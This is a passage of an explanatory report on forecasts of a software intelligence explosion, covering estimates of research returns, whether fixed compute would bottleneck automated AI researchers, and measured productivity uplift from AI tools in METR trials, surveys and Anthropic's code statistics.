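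Eth and Davidson give most weight to the estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, because the systems behind it are the closest of the five to today's language models. They also made a rough estimate of 4 for algorithms in general, based on a large survey in which the median algorithm improved by 28 percent a year on big problems, while US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7 percent a year. They warn readers to be especially sceptical of the estimate of 4.

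Eth and Davidson then raise the estimate for two reasons. First, the image recognition data cover only training efficiency, but developers also improve models after the main training stage, and those gains multiply with the others. Anthropic informally estimated that such improvements increased efficiency about as much each year as better training algorithms did. Adding equal gains from this source doubles the growth rate of efficiency, and so doubles r if effort grew no faster than before. Second, new capabilities, which measures of efficiency partly miss, might double r again. With both additions, their best guess is an r of about 1 to 4.

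Finally, Eth and Davidson lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for a fixed stock of chips. In the past, researchers had more compute for experiments every year, and they could look for easy improvements at each new scale of training. Neither would be true in a software intelligence explosion. They put the probability of such an explosion at 30 to 60 percent, assuming that AI can do all the research, hardware stays fixed and people do not deliberately slow it down.

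All these adjustments are judgements, and they are about as large as the uncertainty in the data. Leaving out the two increases but keeping the reduction for fixed hardware would lower the estimate from 1.4 to about 0.7.

### Problems with the data and the model

Anson Ho, who worked on the 2024 estimates, and Parker Whitfill argued in a 2025 article for Epoch AI that the existing data and models are too weak to settle the question. They made two new estimates of r for language models and explained why they trust neither.

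The first measured effort by the number of published papers, whereas the 2024 study had used the number of authors. Its central value was higher than the one for image recognition, and its whole 90 percent range was above 1. But papers about language are only part of the research that improved language models. For example, the Transformer relies on "residual connections", which owe much to work on image recognition. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of progress, so they had to assume that efficiency grew steadily. They note that reasoning models may have sped up that growth.

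Their second estimate used OpenAI's spending on compute and its staff numbers from 2022 to 2025. Spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. Ho and Whitfill gave compute a weight of 0.67, based on its share of OpenAI's research budget, and assumed that efficiency tripled each year. Using natural logarithms as growth rates, the shortcut gives:

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

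This estimate leaves out researchers outside OpenAI. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at OpenAI, so including it would lower the growth of effort and raise r. The estimate also depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. Some researchers estimate sixfold or tenfold yearly gains for the whole training process, and the same calculation with those rates gives an r of about 1.6 or 2.0, respectively.

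These values leave out the effect of a fixed stock of chips. If compute has a weight of two thirds and stays constant, a 1 percent increase in AI researchers raises research effort by only a third of a percent. A third of r then has to exceed 1, instead of r itself. Ho and Whitfill find that all their central estimates then fall below the threshold, including those for image recognition and reinforcement learning. Even a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency would give only 0.67, and on OpenAI's figures the gain would have to be about 30-fold to reach 1. If researchers cannot make up for a lack of compute at all, no value of r is high enough.

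Ho and Whitfill also doubt that the Jones equation applies to automated AI research. Economists developed it for economies in which research effort and productivity grow by a few percent a year, whereas automation could increase research effort by orders of magnitude in a few years. The equation also sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so with enough of them it predicts almost any amount of progress in five minutes. In reality, experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which the current state of the software limits what extra effort can achieve, but its parameters are harder to estimate.

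Most models also treat progress as a growing number of AI researchers, even though the researchers would become more intelligent too. Nobody knows how many ordinary researchers one much smarter researcher is worth. Ho and Whitfill think that accounting for the gain in intelligence could raise or lower r.

### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill believe that further analysis of the historical data would add little, and propose experiments instead. In one, an organiser would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how many improvements they find. If researchers with small budgets did nearly as well as those with large ones, compute should have a much lower weight, and the reduction for fixed hardware would be smaller. For the loop to sustain itself on the OpenAI figures, the weight would have to be below about 0.16 if efficiency triples each year, or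 below about 0.53 if it grows tenfold each year.

A second set of experiments would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, AI researchers could learn a lot from small runs, and a fixed supply of chips would matter less. If many good ideas help only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest, the estimate of r for fixed hardware should come down.

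Experiments could also vary the training data and the algorithms separately. If these showed that most past progress came from better data, Ho and Whitfill might consider a software intelligence explosion less likely. They accept that experiments are limited too, because testing an idea at the scale of the largest models takes as much compute as training one, and few organisations can afford that.

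### The case for a higher estimate

Eth and Davidson had already considered the dependence on compute before Ho and Whitfill published. They argue that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers can also learn about large models from small ones, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. And if AI labour were plentiful, it could design each experiment more carefully or develop methods that need little compute, such as better prompts and tools for existing models.

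Eth and Davidson also consider how long r could stay above 1. It must eventually reach zero, because there is a limit to what any fixed set of chips can do, and they think it is unclear how quickly it will fall. But they see no good reason to expect that limit to be close to human ability, and the further away it is, the more likely r is to be above 1 when AI takes over the research. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and adulthood, while the largest training runs in early 2025 used nearly 10^26. If a machine could learn as efficiently as a person, training could take at least a hundred times fewer operations. The comparison leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain before birth, so the possible reduction could be smaller.

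The two sides make similar adjustments for fixed hardware. Eth and Davidson divide r by two, and Ho and Whitfill divide it by three. They differ more over what counts as progress. Ho and Whitfill's estimate from OpenAI's figures uses only training efficiency, while Eth and Davidson multiply r by up to four to account for later improvements and new capabilities. Randomising compute budgets would not settle this disagreement, because it depends on how much more research an AI system can do when it gains a new ability.

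## Could automated researchers be held back by a shortage of computing power?

The adjustments for fixed hardware, which divide r by two or by three, are guesses about how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experimental compute. If AI systems took over the research at an AI company, the company might soon have a thousand times as many researchers but the same chips for experiments. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much this shortage would hold the researchers back, and the main attempt to measure it produced two opposite answers.

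### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are substitutes if a producer can use more of one in place of the other, as a farmer can use more fertiliser or more land. They are complements if each is of little use without the other, like lorries and drivers. Economists describe the whole range with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). For AI research it looks like this:

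I = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

In this formula, I is research effort, K is experimental compute and L is research labour, whether human or AI. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. Compute and labour are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At exactly 1, the formula becomes I = K^γ × L^(1−γ).

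Suppose K and L both start at 1 and have equal weights, so research effort also starts at 1. If σ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to:

I = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L)

With ten times the researchers and the same compute, research effort rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. As the number of researchers grows further, the second term shrinks toward zero and research effort approaches a limit of 2. If σ is 1, ten times the researchers raise research effort to the square root of 10, or about 3.2, and there is no upper limit.

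| Elasticity σ | Effort with 10 times the researchers | With 1,000 times | With unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |

The ceiling also depends on the weights. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of about two thirds for compute, the ceiling falls from 2 to 1.5 when σ is 0.5, and from 32 to 7.6 when σ is 0.83.

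Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the conditions under which the feedback loop sustains itself. If σ is above 1, r has to exceed 1, as in the simpler models. If σ is exactly 1, r × (1−γ) has to exceed 1, which is why Ho and Whitfill divide r by three. If σ is below 1, research effort cannot rise past its ceiling, so progress slows as ideas get harder to find. The only exception is a φ above 1 in the Jones equation, but then human researchers could produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

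These are long-run conditions. If σ is only slightly below 1, the ceiling is so high that software could improve enormously before the shortage of compute made much difference.

### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of four companies: OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, Google DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. A company that wants to keep its costs down uses more compute per researcher when researchers become more expensive relative to compute. If the CES formula is right, a 1 percent rise in the relative price of labour raises compute per researcher by σ percent:

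ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

Here w is the wage and p is the price of compute, so σ is the slope of a line through the data. The price of compute fell sharply relative to wages over the period, and the companies bought far more compute per employee. The slope was 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu's second version allows for the possibility that researchers need to test ideas at close to the size of the largest models, which takes more compute as the models grow. Its input is the number of frontier-sized experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. The estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra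 experiments.

A simplified case shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose the price of compute halves while wages and staff numbers stay the same, and the company quadruples both its research compute and the size of its largest training run. Labour is now twice as expensive relative to compute, and each researcher has four times as much compute, so σ is 2. But a frontier-sized experiment now needs four times the compute at half the price, so it costs twice as much as before, while wages are unchanged. The company can still run the same number of these experiments per researcher, so σ is 0 when compute is measured in frontier-sized experiments.

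The two versions therefore have different implications for what researchers need, and the data are too poor to show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Their staff numbers include salespeople and managers as well as researchers, and they pieced together many of the wages from job advertisements and salary websites.

Research compute is the weakest measure. The news site The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied this ratio to every company and year. If the true ratio were different but constant, the error would change only the constant in the equation. If the true ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. The second is especially vulnerable because its compute input is the number of frontier-sized experiments a company can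 run, and a fixed ratio makes that number the same for every company and year.

Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis on parts of the data and with different price measures. The second version always gave a value near or below zero. The first was less stable, falling to 1.49 for the years from 2020, with a standard error of 0.67, and to 0.89 with a different calculation of compute prices. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but a value of 0.89 would make compute and labour weak complements.

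The statistics provide some evidence against the first version. If it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the regression should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate fell from 2.58 to about zero. However, the researchers had calculated research compute from training compute, so training compute was bound to explain most of the variation and leave little for prices to explain.

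Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. One reason is the quality of the data. The other is that nobody knows whether the need for experimental compute grows with the size of training runs.

### How companies use their compute

AI companies spend heavily on experiments. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of this went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to other work, including trial runs, basic research, generating training data, and training unreleased models.

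The total comes from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so it includes a forecast for the last quarter. Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final runs from outside the company. For GPT-4.5, it assumed a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days. Even if all the final runs cost twice the estimate, they would account for only a fifth of the spending.

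Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared these figures with the estimated cost of training the companies' models.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
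|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

About two fifths of the estimated training compute for MiniMax comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost is very uncertain. The shares also measure spending rather than computation. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because jobs fail and researchers stop to fix them, so experiments may account for a smaller share of computation than of spending. Epoch AI cites a report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, with no breakdown between experiments and final runs.

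If companies choose their inputs to minimise costs, an input's share of spending equals its elasticity, so Ho and Whitfill could use OpenAI's budget to set their weight for compute. But that weight is valid only near the current mix of labour and compute. In the worked example, compute starts at half the cost whether σ is 0.5 or 2, so we can't use spending shares to predict what would happen with a thousand times as many researchers.

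A company with a fixed stock of chips could move some of them to research, but this would help only once. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If it had stopped serving users, it could have about doubled its research compute. The AI researchers would also need chips to run on. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models only this use of compute in research and explicitly leaves out experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage of experimental compute would stop the loop.

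### Davidson's replies to the objection

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson, Eth's co-author, discusses the compute bottleneck, which he considers the best objection to such an explosion. Critics at Epoch AI had pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing. With equal weights, this would mean that even unlimited AI researchers could speed up software progress only about sixfold. Davidson had heard of economic estimates that imply ceilings from 2 to 100 times.

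One of his replies, which he also made with Eth, is that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. But this doesn't help if researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. A company that keeps using all its training chips will train a more capable model when its algorithms improve, but the training run will take as much compute as before, and so will an experiment at a hundredth of its size.

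Davidson answers that researchers may be able to learn from ever smaller experiments. He also points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past decade, so the world can now run far fewer near-frontier experiments. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it hasn't. This is good evidence against the extreme case in which σ is zero. It is weaker evidence against milder bottlenecks, because the number of researchers grew over the same period, which may have partly made up for having fewer experiments. The number of experiments inside each leading company may also matter more than the world total, and some of the measured progress may itself have needed larger training runs.

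Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested more directly whether small experiments are enough. He listed 36 pretraining improvements used in the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute each took to develop. Half of them could have been developed with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that compute limits alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

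The other half needed more, and the compute required for the compute-intensive innovations doubled every year. Companies can easily meet that increase while their compute grows severalfold a year. With a fixed stock of chips, they could run only a thirty-second as many of these projects after five more doublings. Counting innovations also gives minor improvements the same weight as major ones, and Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the historical gain came from very few changes. The list leaves out ideas that failed, which companies also have to test.

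Davidson also argues that better researchers would choose and design better experiments. Economic estimates of σ describe what happens when a company adds more workers, whereas automated researchers could also become smarter and faster. He cites a survey in which eight human AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone in their field were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. The median answer was six times faster, which is about the most that unlimited labour could achieve under the manufacturing estimate. If that answer is right, compute is less of a bottleneck in AI research than capital is in manufacturing. But the survey is weak evidence because it was so small and asked about a hypothetical workforce.

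Choosing experiments better also helps only up to a point. If one experiment in ten currently produces something useful, perfect judgement could increase the number of useful results tenfold. After that, the researchers would need smaller experiments or more chips. As ideas became harder to find, each discovery would take more experiments, and progress on fixed hardware would slow down again.

His third reply is that estimates from ordinary industries may not apply to AI research. Economists typically measure σ where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change that ratio by many orders of magnitude. Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because companies eventually reorganise their work around the input that has become plentiful. Automated researchers might reorganise in days or weeks.

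He is right that the manufacturing figure is weak evidence, but this does not show that the true value for AI is higher. A favourable estimate is just as unreliable when extrapolated by several orders of magnitude. And a factory can adapt to a different mix of inputs by replacing its machines, whereas an AI company with fixed hardware can only use its chips in new ways.

Davidson bases his own estimate of σ on how fast he thinks software progress could be. He finds it implausible that unlimited, extremely intelligent AI researchers would speed it up less than tenfold, and concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. This relies on his reasoning and on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour. He accepts that a sceptic could believe the maximum speed is lower.

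He concludes that a shortage of compute probably would not block an explosion in its early stages but could do so later. The values of σ in his range still give different results quite early. With a thousand times the labour, research effort rises tenfold if σ is 0.83 and 32-fold if it is 1. His figures assume equal weights for labour and compute. If compute had a weight of two thirds, the maximum speed-up at a σ of 0.83 would be less than tenfold, and he considers even a tenfold maximum implausibly low.

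Davidson puts the chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10 to 40 percent. He defines an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) in less than a year without more hardware. He also thinks his report with Eth, which in effect set σ to 1, was probably a little too optimistic about substitution.

A shortage of computing power may not be holding companies back yet. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but was not confident in that conclusion.

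### Measuring substitution directly

A laboratory could measure σ by randomly assigning research teams different amounts of labour and experimental compute and comparing how much each team improves an algorithm. Cunningham and colleagues propose this, and Whitfill and Wu say they plan randomised trials of their own. Random assignment removes a problem that affects all the historical data, where managers give more people and chips to the projects they expect to succeed.

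The differences between teams would have to be large. With equal weights, doubling the researchers while keeping compute fixed raises research output by 33 percent if σ is 0.5, by 41 percent if it is 1 and by 46 percent if it is 2. Few experiments could distinguish these increases. With ten times the researchers, output would rise to 1.8, 3.2 or 4.3 times its original level, and the differences would be much easier to detect. If the formula holds, the laboratory could get the same information by keeping each team's staff and cutting its compute to a tenth, which would reduce output to 18, 32 or 43 percent of its original level.

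Cunningham and colleagues consider the full experiment expensive and suggest replacing human labour with AI labour. This would make a tenfold difference affordable, but current AI systems cannot do everything that researchers do, so the result might reflect their weaknesses more than a shortage of compute. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Their answers could show which input they currently value more. But their guesses would have to be accurate to within a few percentage points to be useful for estimating σ, so a survey should also ask about tenfold changes.

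Any of these trials would also need a good measure of progress, because a team with little compute might find many improvements that work in small models but fail in large ones. The laboratory would have to retest them at scale to find out. A trial lasting a few weeks could make compute look like more of a bottleneck than it is, because the teams would have little time to find ways to work with fewer chips.

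## How much faster do engineers and researchers work with AI?

A shortage of compute matters more as AI adds more research labour. AI companies still rely on human engineers and researchers, so for now the labour AI adds is mostly the extra work they get done with its help. Researchers call the factor by which AI tools multiply someone's output "uplift". Estimates range from slightly below 1, meaning AI slowed people down, to about 4. Better tools explain some of the difference. The rest comes largely from what each study counts as output, which may be the time one task takes, the number of lines of code, or the value of a month's work.

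### A randomised trial of early-2025 tools

The best-controlled measurement is already out of date. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. METR recruited 16 developers who regularly worked on open-source projects averaging 1.1 million lines of code. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years.

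Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether the developer could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They finished 246 tasks, which took about two hours each, and reported their own working time, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for.

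Fixing the list of tasks before the coin toss avoids a weakness of earlier field studies, which counted lines of code or pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). With AI, a developer might write longer code for the same function, or split one change into three pull requests, and appear more productive without achieving more.

Tasks took 19 percent longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and after the trial they still believed the cut had been 20 percent. Among outside experts, economists predicted a cut of 39 percent and machine learning researchers predicted 38 percent.

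Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the size of the projects and how well the developers already knew them. They call this part of the analysis speculative, because the trial was too small to compare subgroups reliably.

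The trial covered only 16 people, in a setting that favoured human experts over AI. Becker and colleagues say their result is compatible with large gains on small new projects or unfamiliar code. Engineers at AI companies maintain large systems they know well, but they also write short programs for single experiments. The 19 percent slowdown is therefore a poor estimate of AI's effect at those companies even in early 2025, and it doesn't apply to later tools. The gap of about 40 percentage points between what developers believed and what happened is still relevant, because most of the recent evidence comes from self-reports.

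### Why the trial became hard to repeat

METR began a second trial in August 2025, using newer AI tools, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) published results from more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18 percent less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new developers took 4 percent less, with a confidence interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

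METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of the participants said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

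Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them but doesn't affect the rest. AI then saves 5 of 20 hours, or 25 percent. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the trial includes only six tasks. AI then saves 1 of 12 hours, or 8 percent, and researchers couldn't tell from the data that tasks were missing.

AI agents also made it hard to measure how long a task takes. They can work for some time without supervision, so the developer often starts another task in the meantime. A developer who supervises three agents for an hour could record either an hour or 20 minutes for each task. Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

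METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless concludes that recent models cause "material acceleration". METR bases this partly on conversations with the participants, and is more confident about the direction of the effect than its size. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data to see whether some tasks or developers had large gains despite a small average. The speed-up was 6 percent on average, 12 percent for tasks on which developers had expected AI to save a lot of time, and 25 percent for the developer who gained most. The reanalysis could not include tasks that developers never submitted.

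METR has considered assigning each developer to use AI on all tasks or on none. This would stop developers from choosing which tasks to submit for randomization, but even more of them might refuse to take part, and the trial would need more people to detect the same effect. Shorter experiments with higher pay might work better.

### What technical workers report

Surveys avoid these problems because nobody has to give up AI. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, how much AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. METR also asked in three ways how much AI had changed the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

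Gains in speed and value can differ because people change what they work on when AI makes some tasks faster. Imagine an engineer who spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week on coding and 20 on everything else. AI cuts the coding to 5 hours, and she spends the 15 hours saved on building data dashboards, which AI also makes four times as fast. Without AI, the dashboards would have taken 60 hours and her whole week's output 100, so she can truthfully say that she works 2.5 times as fast. But if an hour of building dashboards by hand is worth only a tenth as much as an hour of her usual work without AI, the value of her week's output has risen by only 15 percent.

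METR prefers the value measure for this reason, though people find it harder to estimate. One question asked how long respondents would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and another asked what fraction of the value they would have produced without it. METR designed the two questions to give roughly equivalent answers, but the answers differed considerably.

The sample is also weak. METR recruited people through GitHub (a website where programmers share code), university directories, social media and its own contacts. Only about 2 percent of those it emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between what people believed and what was measured. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more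 questions. In the two cases where it could see the work, it was confident that the person had overstated the gain.

Respondents said that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times in March 2027. But in March 2025, METR's trial was measuring a slowdown. The two groups did different work, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but the difference is a reason to discount the later figures too. METR considers the averages plausible but suspects that respondents would have given lower numbers if they had thought for longer.

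Anthropic's staff report larger gains. In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a document on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview, which it had not released to the public. Technical staff estimated that the model made them, on average (a geometric mean), about four times as productive as they would be without AI. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave more detail about a poll of 130 research staff, in which the median estimate was also about fourfold. The question was about output on projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude extras such as the dashboards. Anthropic still expects the true figure was somewhat lower, because people may not have thought carefully about the question and tend to overestimate their gains.

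Ryan Greenblatt examines the fourfold claim in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* by asking whether Anthropic would be equally happy if its technical staff lost all AI assistance but did everything four times as fast, including meetings, thinking and writing. He doubts it, and guesses with low confidence that this kind of uplift is about 1.55. "Four times as productive" could also mean something much weaker, such as that the staff would need four times as long to do last week's work without AI, or that the company would need four times as many people. Having four times as many people is less useful than having staff who work four times as fast, because a large team has to coordinate and often has to wait for one step before starting the next.

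In a February 2026 report, Anthropic used an earlier survey of its staff to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR concluded in its review that the survey provided little evidence either way, because it had too few participants, too few answer options and a poorly framed question. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based on other evidence. The Mythos Preview poll was much larger, but Anthropic has published few details about how carefully people answered it.

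### Counting code

Companies can also measure how much code their engineers produce, which doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. It also reports that its average engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier baseline period. Anthropic gives that period as 2024 in one place and 2021 to 2025 in another, but it also says that output per engineer was constant from 2021 to 2024, so the choice of baseline makes little difference.

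We can't infer much about uplift from the 80 percent figure. AI could write most of the code without making the work any faster if engineers spend as long checking the code as they would have spent writing it. The eightfold increase is more informative, but Anthropic itself calls it "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures only the quantity of code, not its quality.

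### From eight times the code to researcher uplift

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out in 2026 how much more research an Anthropic researcher gets done if code output rises eightfold. He defines researcher uplift in the same way as Greenblatt, as the speed-up in all of a researcher's activities that would be as useful as AI. He begins with a simple production function:

Y = C^β × O^(1−β)

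Y is the value of a researcher's output, C is the amount of code, and O is the amount of other work, such as planning experiments, interpreting results and discussing them. The exponent β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. Kwa sets it at 0.5, roughly the median of the values people told him were reasonable. He also assumes that AI doesn't help with the other work, so O stays the same. Output then rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

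This formula assumes that the elasticity of substitution between code and other work, σ, is 1. Here σ measures how easily extra code makes up for a lack of other work, whereas in the previous section it measured how easily research labour replaces compute. Kwa repeats the calculation for other values of σ, assuming that researchers always divide their time in the most productive way.

| Elasticity σ | Speed-up in coding needed for 8 times the code | Share of time on coding with AI | Researcher uplift |
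|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

In the first row, extra code is of little use without more of the other work, so researchers move most of their time away from coding. To produce eight times as much code, they then need each hour of coding to yield 23 times as much. In the third row, code is a good substitute for other work, so researchers spend most of their time on it and need a smaller speed-up. The uplift is almost the same in both cases, partly because the effect of σ happens to nearly cancel out when code output rises by a factor close to e², or 7.4.

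Kwa also uses the eightfold increase to rule out very low values of σ. If researchers needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding would only free the half of their time they had spent coding, and so double their output of both. Their code output could then rise eightfold only if much of the code was useless.

In a more realistic version, AI helps more with low-stakes code, such as a quick plotting script, than with high-stakes code, such as the software for a large training run. If researchers used to split their coding time equally between the two, the eightfold increase could come from a 23-fold speed-up on low-stakes code and a 2.8-fold one on high-stakes code. The researcher uplift is then about 2.5. For the other splits Kwa considers plausible, it is between 2.3 and 2.7.

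All these results treat a line of code in 2026 as equivalent to a similar line from before 2025, and Kwa discusses several reasons why it may not be. One is that AI may use more lines for the same function. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If the true factor at Anthropic is 1.83, code output has risen 4.4-fold after adjustment, and Kwa's more realistic version gives an uplift between 1.8 and 2.1. He doubts that wordiness explains much more than a factor of two, because code per person rose from 2.5 to 8 times the old level after AI was already writing most of it. But he accepts that code might also become bloated when researchers stop reading it.

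Researchers may also produce code of little value, like the dashboards in the earlier example. The model accounts for some of this, since each extra line is worth less than the last. But in the model, people stop coding when something else would be more useful, whereas real researchers may carry on because working with AI is fun. Kwa still thinks the uplift from coding agents alone is probably above 2, with a central estimate of about 2.5.

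His colleague Nate Rush also finds an uplift of 2 plausible, but thinks Kwa draws too much from one number. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold than eightfold. In Kwa's simplest formula, that gives an uplift of 1.6, very close to Greenblatt's guess. Rush also worries more than Kwa about whose code Anthropic counts. If much of the increase comes from people who build products such as Claude Code, researchers may have gained less than the average.

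The result also depends heavily on how much of their time researchers used to spend coding. Kwa assumes one half throughout for simplicity. In the simplest formula, an eightfold increase in code then gives an uplift of 2.8, but the uplift falls to 2 if the share was one third, and further if it was lower. Other errors would make the estimate too low. For example, if AI also makes the non-coding half of the work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift rises from 2.8 to 3.2. Anthropic could narrow the range considerably by publishing how its researchers divide their time and measuring how much of the new code anyone uses.

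### From code to finished software

Studies outside the AI companies suggest that much of the extra code doesn't lead to more software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows developers at a company with a "2x mandate". At the level of AI use the company had reached by April 2026, each developer submitted 2.1 times as many pull requests for new features and 2.6 times as many for fixes. The additional fixes might mean that developers had time for old problems, or that AI-written code caused new ones. The researchers classified pull requests by their titles and had no independent record of what each one achieved. The mandate also gave developers a reason to produce more of whatever the company counted.

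*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured the effects of AI tools at different stages of the work. It used data on the GitHub activity and AI use of more than 100,000 developers, and compared those who adopted a tool with similar developers who had not. The first measure was commits, or saved changes to a project's code. Tools that complete a line as the developer types increased commits by 40 percent. Adding agents that work interactively with the developer raised the total increase to 140 percent, and adding autonomous agents raised it to 180 percent.

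Releases, the versions of a program that developers publish for others to use, rose by only 30 percent, compared with 180 percent for commits. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total app use. They attribute the gap to steps that still depend on people, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more AI effort achieves little without more human effort.

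Kwa's calculation, by contrast, rules out elasticities below about 0.5, though his elasticity concerns coding and other work, while theirs concerns AI and human effort. His lower limit also depends on researchers writing only code that is worth their time, which the GitHub data make doubtful. If Anthropic's eightfold increase shrank in the same proportion as the increase on GitHub (on a logarithmic scale), finished work would increase about 1.7-fold.

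That figure is only a rough comparison. Counting releases understates the gain if each release contains more improvements than the last. Much research code also never needs to be released, because it is only needed for an experiment, so researchers at an AI company may lose less of the gain than developers who publish software. But they still face some of the same limits. At Anthropic, people's capacity to review code has become a bottleneck, and staff now have far more ideas and new projects than the company can pursue.

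### From one task to a whole laboratory

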